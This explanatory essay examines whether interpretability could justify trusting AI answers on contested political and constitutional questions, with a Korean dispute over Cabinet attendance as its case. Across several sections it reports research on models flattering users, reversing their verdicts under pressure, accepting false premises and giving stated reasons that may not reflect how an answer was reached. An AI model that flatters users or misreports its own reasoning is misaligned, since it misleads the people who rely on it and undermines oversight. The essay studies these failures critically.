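# Can interpretability justify trust in an AI's political or constitutional reasoning?

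## An AI answer in a constitutional dispute, and the case for looking inside the model

In October 2026 the president of South Korea and several of his opponents argued over a constitutional question by publishing answers from the same AI system, Google's Gemini. Gemini is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People now ask such models political and legal questions and sometimes cite the answers, though it is hard to judge an answer from its text alone. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does in terms of the activity inside it. If researchers could find out what produced an answer, people might have good reason to trust or distrust it. This is hard to test on political and constitutional questions, because informed people disagree about them and there is no authoritative set of answers to check against.

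### The dispute over Cabinet meetings

South Korea closed its old prosecutors' office on 2 October 2026 and replaced it with two bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. By custom, the heads of investigating bodies had stayed away from Cabinet meetings. According to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Korean daily *Chosun Ilbo*, no prosecutor general attended in the 25 years from 2000, and police chiefs attended three times.

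President Lee Jae Myung ended it in stages. On 30 December 2025 he told agencies under ministries to attend Cabinet meetings unless they had a special reason not to, and the acting heads of the prosecutors' office and the police attended from 20 January 2026, according to *靑 "국무외의서 개별 사건 '수사·공소' 안 다룰 것…수사지휘 인식은 유감"* (문, 2026). On 20 October Kim Ji-yong, who had become the first head of the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency the day before, also attended. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that the opposition objected that Kim's agency may have to investigate the president, the ruling party or government officials, and that his attendance would undermine its neutrality and independence.

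The dispute mixes the question of whether the law lets these officials attend Cabinet, which can be checked in legal texts, with the question of whether they should attend, given what their agencies are for. *與野, 중수청장 국무회의 배석 '공방'* (라, 2026) describes a parliamentary audit on 26 October at which legislators raised the two questions separately. A legislator of the ruling Democratic Party asked Kim whether his attendance was illegal, and Kim answered that it was not. Legislators of the main opposition, the People Power Party, asked whether earlier presidents had ever brought a prosecutor general to Cabinet, and whether Kim should stay away if the public was worried. Yang Bu-nam of the Democratic Party also addressed the second question, arguing that prosecutors had kept out of the Cabinet for 78 years and had failed to stay independent anyway.

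Lee had brought Gemini into the dispute on Wednesday 21 October with a post on X headed "I asked Gemini". 뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) lists the provisions in the post, and the argument is roughly as follows. Article 66(4) of the Constitution places executive power in a government headed by the president. Article 11 of the Government Organization Act has the president supervise central administrative agencies. Article 12(4) of the same Act, as the post cites it, lets heads of important agencies designated by the prime minister sit in on Cabinet meetings and speak about their own business. It would therefore be contradictory for the president to supervise these two officials yet have to exclude them from the government's official meeting, and the case for excluding them is unconstitutional.

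News reports differ on who wrote the post's harshest phrase, "a sophistry". Son (2026), in *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*, attributes it to Lee, while 观察者网 attributes it to Gemini. Reports also quote the answer at length but only paraphrase the question, whose wording matters a good deal for judging the answer.

Within days, opposition politicians and journalists put their own questions to Gemini. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) describes the reply that Na Kyung-won of the People Power Party received. In the most informative attempt, a reporter at the Korean edition of HuffPost asked Gemini one neutrally worded question, restarted it, and asked the same question again (김, 2026, *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*).

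| Who asked | The question, as reported | What came back | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Whether the two heads may attend | The case for excluding them contradicts the Government Organization Act | Yi; 观察者网 |
| Kim Jae-won, People Power Party | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in neutral investigation | It could create a perception of compromised independence | Yi |
| Yoon Sang-hyun, People Power Party | About the attendance of the investigation agency's head | Regular attendance is inappropriate | Yi |
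| Na Kyung-won, People Power Party | Wording not given | Justifying attendance by the president's supervisory power could threaten neutrality | Han |
| *Chosun Ilbo* | Whether it is right to have the heads attend | Attendance is uncommon under the Cabinet rules, and in principle these officials are not among those who attend | 观察者网 |
| HuffPost reporter, first run | How to view attendance in light of the Constitution and the Act | A case for and a case against | 김 |
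| HuffPost reporter, second run | The same words | Attendance is close to a "poison clause" that would disable the agency's independence | 김 |

Some of these answers are compatible. The law may permit something unwise, so Lee's answer about presidential powers and the answer Kim Jae-won got to a question about public confidence in neutrality could both be correct. Where the answers do conflict, readers cannot tell why from the politicians' examples, because the wording, the user and the time all differed. The HuffPost pair is better evidence because the reporter kept the wording fixed. Two runs are very few, but they show that the same question can produce more than one answer, and a posted answer is only one of them. Han notes that Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August, had made the general point that chatbots can respond differently to identical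 questions.

Lee's office denied that he was governing by chatbot. Sung Ki-hong, his senior secretary for public relations, told reporters on 22 October that Lee "only checked facts on laws with the AI", in Yi's translation. According to 문, Sung also said that the post contained no new argument from AI, since Lee had given the same grounds at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October. Lee said that he had cited Gemini to show how far the criticism strayed from basic logic and fact, not because he lacked the answer. He kept to his position, and on 27 October he suggested that the agency's head attend Cabinet meetings about once a month, according to *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 참석, 정치적 중립과 무슨 상관이냐"* (임, 2026).

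Gemini's answer may well have had no influence on Lee's decision. If so, its role was a public one, as an outside opinion that his critics were wrong. "Checking legal facts" describes the article numbers much better than the word "sophistry", which is a judgement about an argument.

Critics attacked both President Lee and his method. Na accused him of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee Jun-seok of the minor opposition Reform Party asked why the country should not simply replace the president with Gemini. In *Stop saying these things about AI*, the columnist Lim (2026) knew of no earlier head of state citing a chatbot to defend a government decision, and thought the post made governing look trivial and invited the ridicule that followed. Lim also observed that people were arguing about the president's method instead of the policy.

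### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The system cuts the user's question into tokens, along with whatever else it places in front of the model: standing instructions from the company, earlier turns of the conversation, sometimes pages from a web search. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers, typically dozens. In each layer, the list for one token takes in information from the lists for other tokens, so that "the chief" can pick up which agency the question is about, and then goes through a further calculation of its own. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. At the top of the stack it converts the last list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token,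 adds it to the text, and runs the process again for the next. The probability of a whole answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ is the product of these steps:

P(answer | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Chance enters when each token is picked, and the formula shows why it can matter so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some point in an answer about the Cabinet question the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that opens a survey of both sides and 0.4 to a token that opens a condemnation. About four runs in ten will condemn. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the arguments that follow an opening condemnation will mostly be arguments for condemning. Something like this could have produced the HuffPost reporter's two answers even if the model didn't change between them.

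Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text token by token, like the rest of their output. The text then becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the result. But the considerations it names may not be the ones that determined the answer.

The model's probabilities come from two stages of training. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which for a question like Lee's will include statutes, commentary, news and a good deal of party polemic. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model further to make the preferred sort of answer more likely. This second stage does much to make a model useful as an assistant, but it also rewards answers that please the people comparing them, whether or not those answers are right. It can leave a model with a tendency to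 give the answer its user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Lim is referring to this when he writes that models tend to agree with the person typing unless that person explicitly pushes them to object. This general tendency does not establish how the model arrived at its answer to Lee.

### What interpretability adds

Anyone who has a model's parameters can record every activation behind an answer, so the calculation is fully accessible in a way that a judge's thoughts are not. But the record is a vast quantity of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability is a set of methods for explaining what a model does in terms of that internal activity. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that go with a concept, such as a political leaning. They alter the activations and check whether the output changes, since a pattern can be present without the model using it. They also try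 to trace which parts of the computation influenced which others as the model produced the answer. All of this requires access to the model's internals, and the readers of Lee's post had only the text.

Asking Gemini why it gave an answer produces more text from the same process, and that text may or may not describe how the answer was produced. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the considerations that actually produced the answer. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, an interview about the Korean case, the computer scientist Bryson (2026) draws this distinction when she says that even if a chatbot reports a source, there is no reason to believe that the output came from that part of its data.

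Two different processes could have produced the answer Lee posted. In one, the model's representation of Article 11 of the Act drives the conclusion, so a researcher who suppressed it would see the conclusion change. In the other, the phrasing of the question first tips the model towards condemning the objectors, and the model then cites the articles because legal condemnations usually contain such citations. Suppressing the representations of the articles would then change the citations but not the conclusion. Both processes could produce the same text, so neither a careful reading of it nor the strength of its legal argument can show which one occurred. Further questions to the model might show this, and so might examining its activations.

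### What trusting the answer could mean

People who argued about whether Lee should have trusted Gemini did not all mean the same thing by "trust", and the case for looking inside a model is much stronger for some kinds of trust than for others.

Trusting an AI's answer may only mean believing that its checkable facts are right. Lee's office defended this kind of trust, which is also the easiest to test. Lee had some reason to test it, since 观察者网 recounts that Lee told Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in April that Gemini sometimes gives answers beside the point. Lee's post cites Article 12(4) of the Government Organization Act for attendance at Cabinet, while 라's account of the audit cites Article 13 of the Act and Article 8 of the Cabinet's own rules. Anyone can read the Act and the rules to see what each provision does, and examining the model's activations would not help with this. Bryson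 likewise points out that readers can check the references for a claim, whether it comes from a chatbot or a person, provided that somebody makes the effort.

Impartiality is harder to check. An impartial answer would stay the same if the other party had asked, or if the question had leaned the other way. Na's accusation that the question was biased concerns impartiality in this sense. 观察者网 reports a related criticism, that AI systems tend to tailor answers to the user's preferences and that Lee quoted his system's answer without allowing for this. Neither charge is proved. Testing them would require Lee's prompt, whatever the system had stored about him, and many runs with different wordings. Experiments of that sort do measure framing effects, which are changes in an answer caused by wording alone. Presenting both sides doesn't guarantee impartiality either. A list of arguments on both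 sides, like the HuffPost reporter's first result, can leave out the best argument on one of them, and a one-sided verdict can be impartial if the case is one-sided. Looking inside the model is attractive here because it might show whether some signal of the user's politics helped produce the answer.

An accurate and impartial answer can still be badly reasoned. Its conclusion has to follow from its grounds, and it has to deal with the best objection. The argument in Lee's post cites Article 11, which gives the president supervision, and the attendance provision, which, as the post describes it, allows certain officials to sit in. To conclude that excluding them would be unconstitutional, the argument needs a further premise about what supervision involves. An opponent could accept all of Article 11 and object only to a seat at Cabinet. The opposing answers also need a further premise, that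 sitting in a Cabinet meeting puts pressure on an investigator or at least appears to. Lee replies that keeping the agency out of public meetings means supervision happens in private. Lawyers can assess all this from the text, but they cannot tell from it whether the stated reasoning is what led to the verdict.

Finally, trusting an answer can mean giving it the authority to justify a public decision or settle an argument. *국정현안 'AI답변' 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026) reports on critics who were concerned with this kind of trust. They asked whether a private company's AI was a proper basis for a public rebuttal in a dispute that called for official legal review or an authoritative interpretation. Lim thinks that even a plausible answer cannot give a political decision legitimacy, the standing that leads people to accept an outcome they disagree with. Authority does not depend on quality, since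 a court's ruling binds the parties even when its reasoning is poor and a law professor's memorandum binds nobody even when it is excellent.

The opposition contradicted itself on this point. At a People Power Party leadership meeting on 22 October, according to 서울신문's *野 최고위 등장한 제미나이 "나는 통치 행위 대신 못 해"* (2026), members heard Gemini's synthetic voice answer that AI cannot take the place of acts of governing. This was an effective joke at Lee's expense but very weak evidence, because if Gemini's output cannot settle who sits in the Cabinet room, it cannot settle what Gemini's output is good for either.

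### The argument for trust

The hope that interpretability could justify trust in an answer like Lee's, or like Na's, can now take a definite form. It needs three premises:

1. Interpretability can show which considerations produced an answer.
2. If those considerations were of the right kind, the answer is justified.
3. People may rely on a justified answer in a contested public decision.

If all three hold, then people may rely on an AI's answer in a public decision whenever researchers find considerations of the right kind behind it. The argument is attractive partly because it requires little agreement at the start. Lee and Na can disagree about the Cabinet as long as they agree on what should and should not influence an answer about it, and then let someone inspect the model.

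The first premise is an empirical claim about what research can do. It requires an explanation that is faithful, not just plausible, and that names the considerations behind an answer. A report that certain activations rose in a certain layer does not yet name a consideration. For the answer Lee posted, an investigator would have to say whether the president's power of supervision affected the verdict, whether the independence of investigators carried any weight against it, and whether the user's apparent wishes had any influence. The explanation would also have to cover an answer many tokens long, in which each token depends on all the earlier ones.

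The second premise depends on what "of the right kind" covers. The text of the Act clearly should influence an answer about what the Constitution permits, while the user's party and the order in which the question lists the options clearly should not. There is less agreement about how much 25 years of unbroken practice should count against a provision that seems to permit a departure from it. Some constitutional lawyers give settled practice great weight and others give it little, and their disagreement is about method, so no further fact about the Korean Cabinet would end it. A question is contested when informed people disagree partly because they hold different values or methods, and no agreed answer key exists. Whether the head of an agency that may one day investigate the president should sit in the president's Cabinet is contested in this sense, but whether the Act contains a provision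 on attendance is not. A person could therefore accept the first premise completely, read a faithful explanation in which every consideration was respectable, and still think that the model had weighed them wrongly.

The third premise is about politics, and it would need defending even if the model were a perfectly honest human adviser. Someone who rejects it can accept that Lee had a sound legal opinion in hand on 21 October, with a faithful account of how it was produced, and still think he owed the public his own reasons and an answer to his critics' strongest argument.

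## What a model's answers show without looking inside it

The argument for trust starts from an explanation of how the model reached its answer. On a rival view, a good record is enough to justify trusting a system, whatever goes on inside it. Records do justify trust in some fields. If a good record were also enough on constitutional questions, nobody would need interpretability to decide whether to trust an answer like the one Lee posted. Whether it is enough depends on what researchers can measure from the outside.

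### Trusting a system for its record

Philosophers developed this view for computer simulations. A simulation of an epidemic runs through far more steps than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that would justify its result. Human time and memory are limited, so most simulations will stay opaque. If justification required checking the steps, nobody would be justified in believing the results of these simulations.

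Their way out is computational reliabilism, which they adapt from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, and a simulation is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true results. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck:

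P(next result is right | reliable process) > P(next result is right | the first was right by luck)

Nobody has to look inside the machine, but Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require someone to have reasons for calling it reliable. They name four sources of such reasons. Engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also build several different models to see whether the same result comes out, look at the history of successes and failures, and ask experts, though expert opinion alone is weak evidence.

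*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends reliabilism to machine learning and contrasts it with transparency, which justifies belief in an output by showing how the algorithm reached it. Interpretability offers this kind of transparency. Reliabilism instead requires that a system's outputs be true most of the time, with evidence of this from technical tests and from the way scientists build and use the system.

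A related argument from medical ethics holds that when knowledge of causes is patchy, a tested result can be a better guide than a convincing explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. But surgeons had a theory of why radical mastectomy should prevent breast cancer from returning, and they kept performing it until clinical trials showed the theory was false. The same caution applies to defending an AI's legal opinion with a neat account of its internal workings.

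Records can also mislead. One neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than its competitors, and it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away asthma patients, whose lower death rate depended on that care.

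Durán makes a similar point with a classifier that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán still considers the system unreliable, because carefully chosen data and settings can produce high accuracy without scientific merit. The labels recorded whom the authorities had convicted or wanted for crimes, so at best the system learned to predict official decisions.

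### The missing answer key

Reliabilism depends on someone being able to tell true results from false ones. Durán and Formanek apply it to propositions that have a truth value. Claiming that a system is right 90% of the time requires a list of right answers to check it against. For the dispute over Cabinet meetings, such a list could cover only the legal facts.

People who disagree about contested questions would score the same model differently, even though those questions may have right answers. Suppose a model decides a hundred disputed constitutional cases. Suppose also that a lawyer who reads constitutions by their original meaning marks 80 of the decisions correct, while a lawyer who thinks their meaning develops over time marks 35 correct. Even if both lawyers scored the decisions honestly, neither one's score would give the other a reason to trust the model.

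Researchers therefore score models against substitutes, an obvious one being court decisions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a 2026 study, tests OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on forecasting cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A ruling settles whether a forecast was right, even if the ruling itself was wrong. A new ruling can also change which answer counts as right. Until 24 June 2022, American precedent held that states could not ban elective abortion before a fetus is viable. That day, the Supreme Court held in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that they could. A model that kept following the old precedent would have gone from right to wrong, though the text of the Constitution had not changed.

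A model's answers can also be compared with public opinion. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) put 32 Supreme Court disputes to eight models, collected 30 answers from each model on each case, and compared them with surveys of at least 1,500 Americans per case. They also searched public collections of training text for documents on the same issues and had a model grade how far each document supported the Court. The models' answers strongly tracked the lean of the training text but did not correlate strongly with the surveys. This is at most suggestive about today's systems, because the models were mostly small ones from 2024 or earlier and only two had trained on exactly the text examined. Even a close match with public opinion would be an odd reason to trust a model's constitutional reasoning, since the public can split along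 party lines. In a case on pandemic limits on worship, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

Models' answers can also be checked against governments' stated reasons. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models for the likely official justification of each of 15 Romanian legislative changes. Another model then graded the answers against the real memoranda on a five-point scale. Two GPT-5 models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged just over 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Even so, while the models did well on standard business such as adopting European directives, they gave plausible reasons with no basis in the record for politically unusual proposals. Haiku in particular tended to give the right kind of argument but get details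 wrong, for example by inventing article numbers. Legislators who already knew the file would notice these errors, but they are also the ones who least need the model's help.

Legal experts can also write an answer key for something narrower than the verdict. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow*, Gubelmann and Hongler (2026) drew on legal expertise and the philosophy of language to build datasets on three constitutional questions from three constitutional systems, in two languages. They ran 196,000 evaluations on 19 models, which gave the correct label less than 70% of the time. How poor that is depends on the number of labels, since random guessing between two would be right 50% of the time. The more telling result is that logically irrelevant aspects of the reasoning heavily influenced the models. Models that write out their reasoning before answering had no clear advantage. Moderately sized models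 that don't do this outperformed both the openly available reasoning models and OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

If a model fails a test like this, which has no answer key for the verdict, people on both sides of a dispute can have a reason to distrust it. Passing is not as strong a reason to trust it, because a model can ignore every irrelevant detail and still apply a method that one side rejects.

### Checkable facts and false premises

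Answers about legal and political facts can be checked, and the interesting failures occur when the question itself contains a mistake. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested models by asking about a judge's dissent in cases where that judge had not dissented, and for the year in which the US Supreme Court overruled cases that it had never overruled. The models tended to accept the false premise and answer anyway, more often for lower courts. Llama 2 sometimes avoided accepting the premise only by wrongly denying that the case or the judge existed.

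Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, ran a similar test on German politics. They took the parties' positions on 38 claims from a public voting-advice tool for the 2024 European elections. They asked three models directly whether a party held a position, and then asked loaded questions that assumed a false position. One loaded question was whether voters resented that the far-right AfD was not in favor of permanent border controls. The AfD is in favor of them, but a Llama model answered that there were signs many voters were angry about it. If a model gives a party's position correctly when asked directly but then goes along with the opposite in a loaded question, lack of information does not explain the error.

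These were older models, and current ones may not fail at the same rate. The design is still useful for disputes like the Korean one. A politician's question can assume that a practice is illegal, or that the objection to it is sophistry, and a model may write a fluent defense of that premise instead of correcting it.

Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's legal judgments. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether clauses in German employment contracts were lawful, and describes a decline in accuracy from "overthinking". Models are easier to test on contract clauses than on constitutional disputes, because lawyers can more often agree on the right answer.

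### Asking the same question again

The HuffPost reporter ran one question twice. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeated questions on a much larger scale, using 500 U.S. federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had a model reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed, and told it to make both sides equally strong. Then they asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should win.

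The study measured stability as the share of runs that gave the more common answer. If a model favors one party in 14 of 20 runs, for example, its stability is 70%. The study called a model unstable on a question if its answer ever switched between runs.

| Model (all from 2024) | Questions with at least one switch | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
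| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. At that setting, the system should always pick the most probable token and give the same answer every time. The answers still varied, and the researchers could not establish why because the companies keep the systems closed. Rounding is one possible cause. Computers add long series of decimals in varying orders and on varying machines, so the totals can differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference could decide which one the system picks, and the rest of the answer would follow from that choice.

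A legal expert then compared pairs of opposite answers that the same model gave to the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair weighed the arguments or interests differently. In a free speech case, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers on that point varied between runs. Someone who read only one of these opinions would have had no reason to suspect that the same model had also reached the opposite conclusion.

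A single published answer is weak evidence of what a model tends to conclude if its answers vary between runs. If a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and the opposite answer in 30%, two independent runs agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who wants the less common answer has an 83% chance of getting it at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). Even 20 identical answers leave some doubt, because a model that switches its answer in 5% of runs will still give the same answer in all 20 runs about 36% of the time.

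A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent of the three, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the judges themselves had split on every case. The models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, considerably more than with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have slanted the questions, or that similar training pushes models toward similar answers. If training is the reason, a politician who gets the same answer from three chatbots has fewer than three independent opinions.

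They also tried 50 of the questions on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It switched its answer on 28% of them, even though its temperature was fixed at 1, which tends to make answers vary. Reasoning may therefore have reduced the switching, but it didn't eliminate it.

### Changing the wording

In 2024 an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", because an insurance dispute depended on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judges often give great weight to how ordinary speakers would understand a legal text. A model's answers about ordinary meaning are easier to check than its answers to most constitutional questions, because researchers can compare them with surveys of ordinary speakers.

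Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, made that comparison with 138 insurance scenarios that 1,338 Americans had already judged. They tested 14 openly available models and GPT-4, asking about each scenario in nine ways while keeping the facts and the policy the same. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another ended with "no or yes". Others asked whether he was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was. Others offered the two outcomes as options A and B, then swapped them. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, so they didn't have to interpret rambling replies.

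Slight changes of format could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' judgments correlated at best moderately with human judgments. Some models matched people fairly well on some versions of the question, but this varied with the model's family, its size and the phrasing, so a judge could not rely on any one phrasing being safe.

A small test can miss such effects. Purushothama and colleagues describe earlier work by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who used a model to help write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions. A previous study had used 20. Choi found that the answers depended considerably on phrasing. A party with money at stake could test paraphrases in the same way and submit the one that produced the answer it liked best.

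### Arguing back

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden asked two 2024-era models, GPT-4 (through ChatGPT) and Claude 3 Opus, to act as a Supreme Court justice and decide two questions, on abortion and on race in university admissions, under the law as it stood on 1 June 2022. In separate conversations, they named no interpretive method, asked for the liberal "living constitutionalism" of Justices Brennan and Marshall, or asked for originalism, which follows what the public would have understood the text to mean when it was adopted.

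They described originalism in two ways. The longer description said that the original meaning is settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. Otherwise a judge may turn to precedent, institutional competence and moral reasoning. The figure comes from a range of 60% to 90% suggested by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, so somebody had to pick it. The two models gave the same answers throughout:

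| Method in the prompt | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court end the use of race in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| None named | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes in the article's table, no in its discussion |

A model can reasonably answer differently when told to use a different method, as a competent law clerk would. The abortion column is more worrying because two descriptions of the same method produced opposite verdicts. The clerk's employer would know which version of originalism the office followed, but a citizen reading a posted answer may not know there was a choice. Coan and Surden conclude that using a model changes where judgment is exercised but does not eliminate it.

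After each decision, Coan and Surden gave the model standard objections to it, told it to consider them, and asked it to rewrite the decision with a clear yes or no. For a decision in favor of abortion rights, the objections included that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that most states had outlawed it when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Coan and Surden see this as sycophancy and ask which of the two answers a judge should treat as the model's real conclusion.

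The reversals may have causes other than sycophancy. The objections were real legal arguments, and a good judge sometimes changes her mind on hearing one. The prompt also presented only one side's case and asked for a rewrite, which many readers would take as a hint. A better test would include weak objections and objections to a position the model had not taken. Coan and Surden call the exercise illustrative, and note that a robust version would have used the parties' briefs and hundreds or thousands of runs. Still, the reversals show that these models' first answers gave very little indication of what position they would take after one more message.

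### Comparing the political sides

Researchers with access to a system can test for the kind of bias that Na alleged. They keep the substance of a question the same, change only what it reveals about the user, and compare the answers. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, use this method for sycophancy. (The "constitution" in their title is a document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave.) A model rates the same poem, mathematical solution or argument on a five-point scale, once after the user says they like it and once after the user says they dislike it:

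framing gap = average rating after approval − average rating after disapproval

A gap of zero means that the user's opinion made no difference on average. Gaebler and colleagues trained three fairly small open models to reduce this gap. It shrank substantially, including on types of text left out of the training, though some of it remained. They also found a possible source of the gap when they estimated what one of the models, Google's Gemma, in effect rewarded as it ranked answers. Sycophancy had a positive weight, although the document meant to guide the ranking discourages it.

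To measure political lean, the researchers wrote 2,000 questions on 25 American topics with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral framings, and had another model judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would receive each answer more favorably. They raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones, or the reverse, and moved the three models across a range comparable to the spread among existing models. The shift carried over to topics absent from training. A developer can therefore tune a model toward the middle of the scale, where liberals and conservatives would receive its answers about equally favorably. The score doesn't measure whether the answers are right, and a scale built around American liberals and conservatives may not suit a Korean dispute about prosecutors.

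Equal treatment is the wrong standard for some political questions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) sorts questions by type before testing models on them. Questions about how to vote have factual answers and need no balancing. A model should refuse harmful requests. On matters of opinion, it can set out the range of reasonable views or be open about the slant of its answer. The Cabinet dispute falls into more than one of these categories, and a model that gave each side equal weight throughout would get the legal facts wrong.

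Tests on constitutional material have given different results on which way models lean politically, and whether they lean at all. In *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, Bignotti and Camassa (2024) had GPT-4 extract the arguments of the state, the applicants and the court from Italian Constitutional Court cases on bioethics, and then state its own position on each case. A separate model measured which party's arguments GPT-4's were closest to. GPT-4's positions were consistently closer to the progressive readings, and they often mirrored the applicants' arguments and overlooked competing values. Gubelmann and Hongler tested 19 models on a different task and found no uniform political bias. Both results can be correct, because lean may vary with the model, the country and the question. A general reputation for leaning left would then be a poor guide to whether a particular answer about the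 Korean Cabinet was biased.

### The dispute over using models in court

Many of these findings bear on a debate among American lawyers about whether judges should use language models to interpret legal texts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. When the draft appeared, Grimmelmann (2025) said it made an empirical argument, that experiments with models as interpreters give brittle and arbitrary results, and a jurisprudential one, that the usual justifications for using them do not work for judging. Better models might remove the empirical objection, but the jurisprudential one would apply even to a perfectly stable model.

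The best-known defense, *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman 2024), uses well-known contract cases to argue that models can help courts find the ordinary meaning of words in context, quantify how ambiguous a text is, and fill gaps in an agreement. In the landscaping case, Judge Newsom added that models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they have learned from an enormous range of writing, from novels to gossip. In a later case, he described them more modestly as a useful supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

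Model failures weaken the defense less than they might seem to, because it depends on how models compare with what judges use now. Judges already pick among dictionaries and rely on their own intuitions. An imperfect model could still improve on those methods if it were harder to abuse. Coan and Surden agree that any fair assessment has to compare models with human decision-makers, who have biases of their own. The judges in the 500 appeals also disagreed with each other, and a different panel might well have reached the opposite result.

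But the evidence on phrasing directly challenges this comparative claim. If reordering "yes or no" can change the result, a model is quite easy to abuse without leaving a trace in the answer. Courts could reduce the problem by fixing the questions in advance and publishing every run. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) subtitle their paper *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* with the advice *Don't Take Their Word for It*. The defense also depends on the question being about ordinary usage, where a survey can show whether a model is right. It lacks that support on a question like the Korean one, where a survey would only show how many people are on each side.

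### Why an answer shifts

The experiments on verdicts and interpretation mostly used models that companies have since replaced, and the newer ones may well give more consistent answers. But consistent answers wouldn't show what the models are consistently responding to. Outside tests can show that an answer changed when the prompt changed, or that it changed when the prompt stayed the same, but they usually can't rule out several possible causes.

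On the admissions question, Coan and Surden report a fairly strong consensus among academics that affirmative action is consistent with the original public meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. Yet both models decided against it when given the short originalist prompt. Coan and Surden suggest, though they say they can't be sure, that the models may have learned from their training data that originalists tend to be political conservatives, and so produced the conservative result. The models may instead have weighed the historical evidence and found it too weak to support affirmative action, or repeated the conclusion of well-known originalist judges. The opinion could read the same whether the models treated "originalism" as a party label or as a method.

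Further outside tests could narrow this down. A researcher could describe the method without naming it and see whether the verdict changes. She could also attach the method's name to a liberal justice, or supply the historical evidence directly. These are good experiments, and they take less work than examining activations. But each one tests only a cue that somebody thought to vary, and it measures a tendency over many runs. If a model sides with its user's party in 60% of runs, that doesn't establish whether the user's party influenced the one answer that a president posted.

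## Whether a model's written reasons produced its answer

Outside tests measure a model's tendencies over many runs, but the model also writes an explanation of a single answer. This is the only explanation most users will see. If it were faithful, nobody would need to examine activations, and readers of Lee's post could learn from the text whether Article 11 or the president's apparent wishes had produced the verdict.

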